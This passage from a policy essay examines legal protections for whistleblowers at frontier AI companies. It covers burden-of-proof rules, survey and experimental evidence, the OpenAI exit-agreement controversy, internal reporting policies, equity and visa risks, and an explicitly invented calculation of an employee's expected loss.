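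Feldman and Lobel's *The incentives matrix* (2010) used a series of experimental surveys to compare rewards, liabilities, duties and protections as ways of getting people to report illegal conduct. Such surveys can change one legal incentive at a time, which is hard to do with real laws. Their weakness is that respondents risk nothing by saying they would report. In a 1992 GAO survey, most federal employees said they were willing to report misconduct, but only half of those who had seen some in the previous year had reported it.

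An experimental survey would still be an inexpensive way to study the burden of proof. Researchers could describe the evaluator's situation to AI company staff, tell half of them that she would have to prove retaliation and the other half that the company would have to disprove it, and ask what they would do in her place. Even if participants in both groups overstated their willingness to report, the difference between the groups would be informative. That difference would be a rough upper limit on the rule's effect in practice, because the researchers would have told every participant the rule, which employees may not otherwise know.

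### Whether employees know the rule and trust it

A lighter burden of proof can directly encourage an employee to report only if she knows about it, believes it would protect her, and gives it some weight in her decision. The Hamburg participants understood their rules because the researchers explained them and checked everyone's understanding before the game began, but most employees know far less about the rules that apply to them.

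Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees are often unaware that regulators run whistleblowing programmes, which is one reason regulators now publicise them. Someone who does not know that a programme exists is unlikely to know the difference between a contributing factor and a but-for cause. Federal law requires agencies to train their employees in whistleblower rights, but in 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board found that far too many had not been trained.

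AI staff may be better informed about whistleblower law. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who signed the 2024 open letter knew enough about it to criticise it. But the signatories are not typical of their colleagues, and they criticised what the law covers, not the burden of proof.

Even employees who know their rights may reasonably doubt that those rights will protect them. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) cites a 1990 government report in which fewer than 10 per cent of the inspectors who enforce workplace safety law said that workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

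With confidentiality agreements, an employee's beliefs can matter more than the law. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) draws on interviews with four federal agencies and six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. Most of the specialists at those organisations said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements discourage people from reporting. They explained that even an agreement no court would enforce can do this, because the employee does not know it is unenforceable. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, said some people had refused to cooperate because of their agreements. Others had cooperated only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its answers.

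GAO chose its interviewees for their experience and did not survey employees, so it can describe how these agreements deter people but cannot estimate how many. The agreements could plausibly have the same effect at AI companies, where staff routinely handle secrets. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, but an employee who has signed a broadly worded agreement may not realise that part of it is void.

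Regulators can act against attempts to impede reporting without having to prove motive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission prohibits impeding people from reporting to it. By November 2024, according to GAO, it had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reporting and only five over retaliation. In a case about a contract, the commission can rely on the contract's wording, so nobody has to prove why a manager fired someone.

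How much weight employees give to retaliation is less clear. In the 2010 survey of federal employees, saving lives mattered more to respondents than any punishment or reward, and whether the agency would act on a report mattered more than fear of the consequences. Respondents may have presented themselves too favourably, and the unemployment-benefit results suggest that fear influences behaviour more than people admit. But a belief that reporting is pointless was also the most common reason for silence in 1983 and 1992. If the evaluator expects her head of safety to ignore her, no burden-of-proof rule gives her a reason to speak, though SB 53's monthly updates to anonymous reporters might.

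Employees who consult a lawyer have less need to know the burden-of-proof rule themselves, because the lawyer can tell them whether their case is worth bringing. However, two of the specialists GAO interviewed said that legal fees deter people. In the 1992 survey, 43 per cent of the federal employees who suffered reprisal or threats took no action. Of those who did act, fewer than 10 per cent said their situation improved.

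Under most realistic assumptions, a lighter burden of proof for employees would directly persuade only a small share of a company's safety staff to report concerns, because they would have to know about the rule, trust it, and be swayed by it. To take invented figures, if 30 per cent knew about the rule, half of those trusted it, and it changed the decision of a fifth of those who trusted it, it would directly persuade 3 per cent of the staff.

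Seeing a colleague dismissed probably influences employees more than a statute does. One specialist told GAO that visible retaliation discourages other employees from reporting. Nobody has established whether OpenAI retaliated against Korbak, Wang and Balesni, but their colleagues could read about the dismissals in the newspapers, and very few of them have probably read section 1107.1.

### Whether employers change their behaviour

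Employers are much more likely than their staff to know the burden of proof, because they have lawyers to tell them. A company that expects to lose a retaliation case may decide not to fire a critic, and its employees may come to feel safer without knowing about the law. The company may also remove the hazard, since it can no longer rely on fear to stop people from reporting it.

The best evidence for this indirect route comes from workplace injuries. Under at-will employment, American employers can generally dismiss someone for any reason. From the 1970s, courts in many states made an exception for employees fired for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. In the 2024 version of their study, Johnson and colleagues estimate that this exception explains 14 per cent of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994.

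States adopted the exception at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in injury rates between states with and without it. Fifteen states had adopted it by 1980, and 42 had by 1990. Rates of workplace injury and illness fell by 11 to 13 per cent after a state adopted the exception. The improvement began the following year and lasted several years. Employers also complied better with safety regulations, which supports the idea that they were removing hazards rather than discouraging workers from recording injuries.

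This result is impressive for a rule that many workers had probably never heard of, but the study counted injuries rather than reports or firings, so it does not measure whistleblowing. The exception also protected workers who claimed injury compensation. Those claims directly raise an employer's insurance costs, so some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with workers reporting safety concerns. The study also compared having protection with not having it, under whatever burden of proof each state's courts applied, so it does not isolate the effect of the burden of proof.

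State statutes had weaker and less consistent effects than the court-made exception. Statutes protecting whistleblowers may have reduced injuries, but the estimate depended on how the researchers calculated it. Statutes protecting compensation claims had no detectable effect. Reductions in injuries were larger in states whose statutes imposed larger penalties. Under the court-made exception, by contrast, an employee could win punitive damages, which can far exceed lost pay.

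The burden of proof affects an employer's expected cost of retaliating by changing the chance that it has to pay, much as a penalty does by changing the amount. A lighter burden on the employee should therefore deter retaliation somewhat, but not much if the employer would pay little after losing. California's maximum civil penalty for retaliation, $10,000, is negligible for a frontier AI company even if it is certain to pay. Damages in a private lawsuit would be a bigger deterrent.

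Johnson and colleagues also found that the exception reduced injuries much more at unionised employers. Unions tell workers about their rights and help them make claims, so the threat of a claim is more credible. Non-profits that advise AI whistleblowers could give some of this help to employees without a union, if those employees know about them and trust them.

The federal surveys do not fit this optimistic account, since employees perceived no less reprisal after 1989 than before. One possible reason is that a government agency has no profits to protect, so the prospect of paying compensation may worry its managers less than punitive damages worry a company. Another is that employers can respond to a stricter law either by no longer retaliating or by documenting their reasons more carefully and waiting a little longer before they retaliate. A high standard of proof makes this concealment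 harder but not impossible.

### Whether protection attracts poor reports

Critics of generous protection worry that employees will report for the wrong reasons, particularly if they expect to be fired anyway. In the Hamburg experiment, belief-based protection raised the share of unproductive employees who would make a false report from 23 to 81 per cent. Among productive employees, who had little to fear if they kept quiet, the share rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The productive employees who always made false reports tended to dislike risk more than those who never did, so they may have been protecting themselves against a very unlikely dismissal.

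The false reports made reporting a less reliable sign of misconduct, which lay behind 71 per cent of reports when there was no protection but only 58 per cent under belief-based protection. Prosecutors responded by investigating fewer reports, and they became more sceptical as the game went on, investigating 73 per cent of reports in the first ten rounds and 57 per cent in the last ten.

Mechtenberg and colleagues found that more employees spoke up under belief-based protection, but the authorities acted on slightly less of the misconduct. With both types of employee weighted equally, a report led to an investigation in about 65 per cent of misconduct cases without protection, 60 per cent with belief-based protection and 68 per cent with fact-based protection. They also found that belief-based protection did not reduce misconduct by employers.

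The contributing-factor rule is less open to this abuse than the rule in the experiment. Employers in the experiment dismissed almost every unproductive employee when they could, and a report made that impossible. Under the contributing-factor rule, the same-action defence still lets an employer dismiss a poor performer who has made a report. Employees have an incentive to report defensively only where the employer has a good reason to dismiss them but weak evidence for it. The legal scholars and practitioners who raise this worry are right that the motive exists, but the 81 per cent figure greatly overstates how much abuse to expect under existing law.

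The game also gave employees only two choices, to report or stay silent, so a false report looked exactly like a true one. An evaluator at an AI company can attach test results, and whoever receives them can ask questions, which would make an invented danger harder to pass off as real.

Evidence from real complaints is more reassuring. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found more complaints, more violations and higher penalties when unemployment benefits rose, so at least some of the additional reports were useful. After Congress lightened the burden of proof for truckers, trucking complaints to OSHA grew no faster than section 11(c) complaints.

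Even paying for information does not necessarily lower its quality. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and receive part of the money recovered. Appeals court decisions that increased the financial incentive led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations, and the government joined a larger share of the lawsuits. That share should have fallen if the higher rewards had mainly attracted worthless claims.

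Reward programmes do attract some very poor reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission told the Government Accountability Office that two people had sent it more than 14,000 tips in fiscal 2024. The Internal Revenue Service receives hundreds of purely speculative claims and says that processing them costs far more than they are worth. These programmes offer money for tips from the public. A retaliation law gives a remedy only to people who worked for the company and suffered for reporting, so it gives outsiders no reason to send thousands of messages. The commission's defences against poor reports include a test to block automated submissions and a rule that lets it bar people who repeatedly claim rewards for irrelevant tips.

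For frontier AI, the more realistic worry is sincere reports that the recipient cannot assess. A safety inspector can check a blocked fire exit against a regulation. An official in a state attorney general's office who receives a warning about a lawful but dangerous model has no such rule to apply, and may lack the expertise to tell a serious test result from an ordinary one. That official would be much like the Hamburg prosecutors, who could not tell good reports from bad ones and increasingly ignored both. Hiring people who can assess the evidence would address this problem without increasing the risk to the person reporting.

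## What an AI lab employee stands to lose by reporting

A warehouse worker fired for reporting a hazard mainly loses wages. An employee of a frontier AI company can also lose shares worth several times her salary and, if she is on a work visa, her right to stay in the country. Few other companies do the same work. She may also have signed agreements that leave her unsure what she can say. The burden of proof mainly affects her chance of compensation after the company retaliates, and that chance is a small part of what she has to weigh.

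### Shares that staff cannot freely sell

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. Equity normally vests in stages, so an employee who leaves early keeps only part of it. While a company is private, even vested shares are hard to sell, and the main opportunity to do so is a tender offer, a sale that the company organises.

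In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them each sold the maximum of $30 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires who each cashed out*. Only people who had held their shares for at least two years could sell. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out about $14 billion in total by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). OpenAI then bought back about $7 billion of shares itself, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Outside investors had bought the shares in earlier sales.

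The company decides when to hold a share sale and who can take part, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as enormous leverage over employees. Former staff could sell in both of OpenAI's recent sales, so leaving does not automatically exclude someone. But a former employee who criticises the company has no guarantee of being included in the next one.

Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company went public and a waiting period ended. "So I'm just stuck," he told Roytburg (2026). Ho was not a whistleblower, but an employee in his position would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the company. A listing would eventually ease this pressure, since staff could sell their shares on the open market. It would also give staff whistleblower protection under Sarbanes-Oxley, but only for reports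 of fraud and securities violations.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, mainly on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting rapid development ahead of safety. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement in OpenAI's exit papers, which would have barred him from criticising the company. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he expected to lose vested equity equal to about 85 per cent of his family's net worth by refusing. News outlets estimated that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

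In May, Vox reported that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity. A few days later, Gizmodo reported that leaked documents suggested he had known.

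OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing terms unless the promise was mutual. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements. Only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

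No burden-of-proof rule would have helped Kokotajlo. OpenAI had not fired him, so there was no dismissal to explain, and the threat to his equity was written into the company's own documents. He needed a law that banned the agreement or stopped the company from taking his equity for refusing to sign. He kept his equity after the press coverage, without a court ruling, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still limited what he could say.

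### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, to create anonymous reporting processes, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

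OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. That criticism is fair if the letter is read as a warning, but the signatories were asking for permission to give such details, which their confidentiality agreements might have forbidden.

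Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. The commission has not announced any action in response.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. The policy now treats "AI Safety Concerns" as a separate category, covering any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers or society (OpenAI, 2026). Its examples include gaps in "red-teaming, or launch processes", so the evaluator could report the shortened tests without identifying a law, a specific danger or a possible catastrophe. None of the statutes discussed so far covers her original complaint as clearly.

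OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation but does not specify who must prove the reason for a dismissal. AIWI warns that the protection may be voluntary rather than legally binding. If so, the evaluator could show that OpenAI had broken its own policy and still have no legal claim. The policy also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, and a company accused of retaliating would probably describe its conduct that way.

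OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and to update the reporter within 30 days, but its policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. When an employee raises a safety concern, the compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and they can refer the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The review may suit a genuine disagreement about risk, but it will disappoint an employee who thinks the right people had full information and still made a reckless decision.

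OpenAI staff may report to government authorities without telling the company first. According to OpenAI (2026), its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. An employee with confidential test results therefore has to know which disclosures whistleblower law protects before she can tell what her contract allows.

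Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, covers less but makes a clearer promise about public criticism. It sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not answer to the official in charge of it. Most whistleblower laws do not protect public disclosures, but Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

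The promise covers criticism rather than confidential documents, so it would not necessarily let an employee publish test results. AIWI points out that Anthropic's separate policy on reporting breaches and preventing retaliation does not cover every violation of law. Anthropic revised that policy in early 2026, adding more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to the update log for its scaling policy. The evaluator could use this process if the scaling policy required the tests that the company shortened.

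Other companies have promised less than Anthropic. AIWI reports that the January 2026 AI Safety Index, an outside assessment, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for making clear that its agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each received 7, and Meta and xAI received zero.

These policies may not change much. According to The Information, several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against legislation that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets might get out. A company can also withdraw or rewrite its own policy far more easily than a legislature can change a statute.

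Many employees do not trust the internal channels either. AIWI's *AI Companies* draws on interviews and an anonymous survey of insiders. One respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. These insiders may not be typical, but their worry is reasonable. A manager can leave a critic out of meetings or give her less interesting work, and each step may be too small to count as an adverse action.

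### Visas and a small hiring market

Many staff at frontier AI companies hold work visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship. Gitau and colleagues mention the H-1B, the most common, as well as the O-1 and L-1. If the company fires such an employee, she may have to leave the country with her family and lose years of progress towards permanent residence, which a judgment in her favour several years later would not undo.

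Visa status also affects how useful the usual remedies are. An employee who has gone abroad will find it harder to pursue a lawsuit and may be unable to accept reinstatement without a new visa. The federal AI whistleblower bill forbids harassment, demotion and blacklisting but does not mention immigration status.

An employee who can stay in the country still has to find another job. Only a few companies train frontier models, so someone who specialises in testing them for dangerous abilities has few other potential employers. Independent evaluators offer some of the same work, but they often depend on the companies for access to models and may hesitate to hire someone a company distrusts. The law can forbid blacklisting, but an applicant seldom learns why a company turned her down.

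The later careers of the "Right to Warn" signatories are fairly reassuring. Neel Nanda, the only named signatory who still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind when the letter appeared, leads a research team at Google DeepMind. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic, and Jacob Hilton runs a research non-profit. But the people who sign such a letter by name may be those with the best job prospects. General criticism of the industry is also less likely to put off an employer than a report that accuses particular managers.

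### An invented calculation

A simple formula shows how much the burden of proof matters to an employee deciding whether to report:

Expected unrecovered loss = chance of retaliation × loss × (1 − chance the law covers the report × chance of winning if it does × share of the loss recovered)

Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the company will retaliate, and that retaliation would cost her $2,000,000, roughly the amount Kokotajlo expected to lose. Her expected loss is then $1,000,000 before any compensation. The other figures in the table are also invented, although Gitau and colleagues suggest that remedies excluding equity might replace only 20 to 30 per cent of an employee's loss.

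| Situation | Chance of coverage | Chance of winning if covered | Share recovered | Expected unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 30% | 15% | 30% | $986,500 |
| Lighter burden of proof | 30% | 30% | 30% | $973,000 |
| Certain to win if covered | 30% | 100% | 30% | $910,000 |
| Complete coverage and recovery | 100% | 15% | 100% | $850,000 |
| The same, with a lighter burden | 100% | 30% | 100% | $700,000 |

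In the starting case, she can expect to recover only 1.35 per cent of her loss. Doubling her chance of winning reduces her expected loss by $13,500, which is unlikely to change anyone's mind about risking $2 million. Even if she were certain to win whenever the law covered her report, her expected loss would still be $910,000.

If coverage and recovery are complete, the same change in the burden of proof is worth $150,000, about 11 times as much. A lighter burden is therefore most valuable when the statute already covers the report and replaces what the employee lost.

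The formula leaves out deterrence, which could matter more than compensation. If the lighter burden made the company slightly more cautious, so that the chance of retaliation fell from 50 to 49.3 per cent, the evaluator would gain about as much as she does from doubling her chance of winning. But in the starting position, the company can expect to pay only $27,000 in compensation, and doubling her chance of winning raises that to $54,000. Neither amount would deter a company that can spend $7 billion on a share buyback, although bad publicity might.

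Settlement is also missing, although an employee with a better chance of winning can negotiate better terms. Even if the law probably didn't cover her report, the company might pay her something to avoid a public dispute.

Delay makes compensation worth less to her. Lawson waited nearly eight years for a verdict. At a 5 per cent annual return, a dollar paid after eight years is worth about 68 cents today, unless the court adds interest. Her loss could also be much larger than $2 million if she can no longer find work at a frontier company, because she would keep losing income after the case ends.

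The formula also leaves out conscience. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth to remain free to criticise OpenAI, even though he did not yet know what he wanted to say. Someone like him may speak regardless of the expected loss, while a colleague with a family and a visa may stay silent even if the law cuts that loss by a third. The formula is therefore better for comparing legal changes than for predicting who will report.

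### Remedies other than the burden of proof

The federal bill would award twice the lost back pay but does not mention equity. Courts have treated lost equity inconsistently. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages, and propose adding equity to the bill's definition of back pay. In the starting position above, full recovery would save the evaluator $31,500, more than twice what she would save if her chance of winning doubled.

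About half of an Anthropic engineer's pay is in cash, so double back pay that ignored equity would nearly replace her total pay while the case lasted. An older grant of shares that has since risen in value would be harder to replace. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in August 2026, partly because of new investment. Ho thought the shares could plausibly fall by half after a listing. A statute that names equity should therefore also specify the date judges must use to value it.

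Sayidali and colleagues would expressly define taking back equity as retaliation. That would address the threat Kokotajlo faced, but a company could still let a critic keep her equity and exclude her from the next share sale. The bill's general ban on discrimination might cover such an exclusion, but naming it explicitly would be safer.

Of these changes, the ban on silencing agreements that Gitau and colleagues propose seems to me the most useful to an employee who has not yet decided whether to report. It is modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, which the commission can enforce without showing that an agreement silenced anyone. One case under that rule in fiscal 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. However, the fines they propose apply only to violations of the subsection on retaliation. Unless Congress puts the ban in that subsection or extends the fines to cover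 it, the Labor Department might have no way to penalise a company that uses such agreements.

Temporary reinstatement reduces the loss itself. If a court order continued the evaluator's salary and vesting during the lawsuit, cutting her potential loss to $1,000,000, her expected unrecovered loss would fall from $986,500 to $493,250. SB 53 already lets covered employees ask for such an order. Gitau and colleagues suggest that the federal bill copy a different California provision, under which a state official asks the court to act after finding reasonable cause. That would save the employee legal costs, but she would have to wait for the official.

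An AI company would object to restoring an employee's access to dangerous models or security systems after saying it no longer trusts her. A judge could instead order the company to keep paying her and let her shares vest without restoring that access. She would lose much less, and the company could not complain that the order endangered its secrets.

Gitau and colleagues would treat withdrawing an employee's visa sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation. An employee with a credible, documented claim could receive permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. She would not have to win first, which is essential if her visa would otherwise expire before a decision. Some employees facing dismissal might complain merely to stay longer, but requiring documents that show both the report and the employer's response should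 limit this.

Anonymous channels work by making retaliation less likely. If anonymity halved the chance of retaliation, the evaluator's expected loss would also fall to $493,250. OpenAI states that it cannot use its hotline's metadata to identify reporters, but that does not protect a reporter if only five people knew about the problem. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. That could help an employee who is unsure whether a test result is alarming and does not want to risk her job over a misunderstanding.

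Rewards could offset the loss even if the employee never proved retaliation. But if the hazard breaks no law, there is no government penalty from which to pay a reward. Even if a company violated SB 53's safety rules, a 30 per cent reward would be at most $300,000, because the maximum penalty is $1 million. Gitau and colleagues suggest accelerated vesting as another incentive, which would give an employee her unvested shares early. This could come closer to matching what she stands to lose, and it would not depend on a government penalty. But they describe it as an incentive to report violations of the law, so it would have to be extended to reward a warning about a lawful danger.
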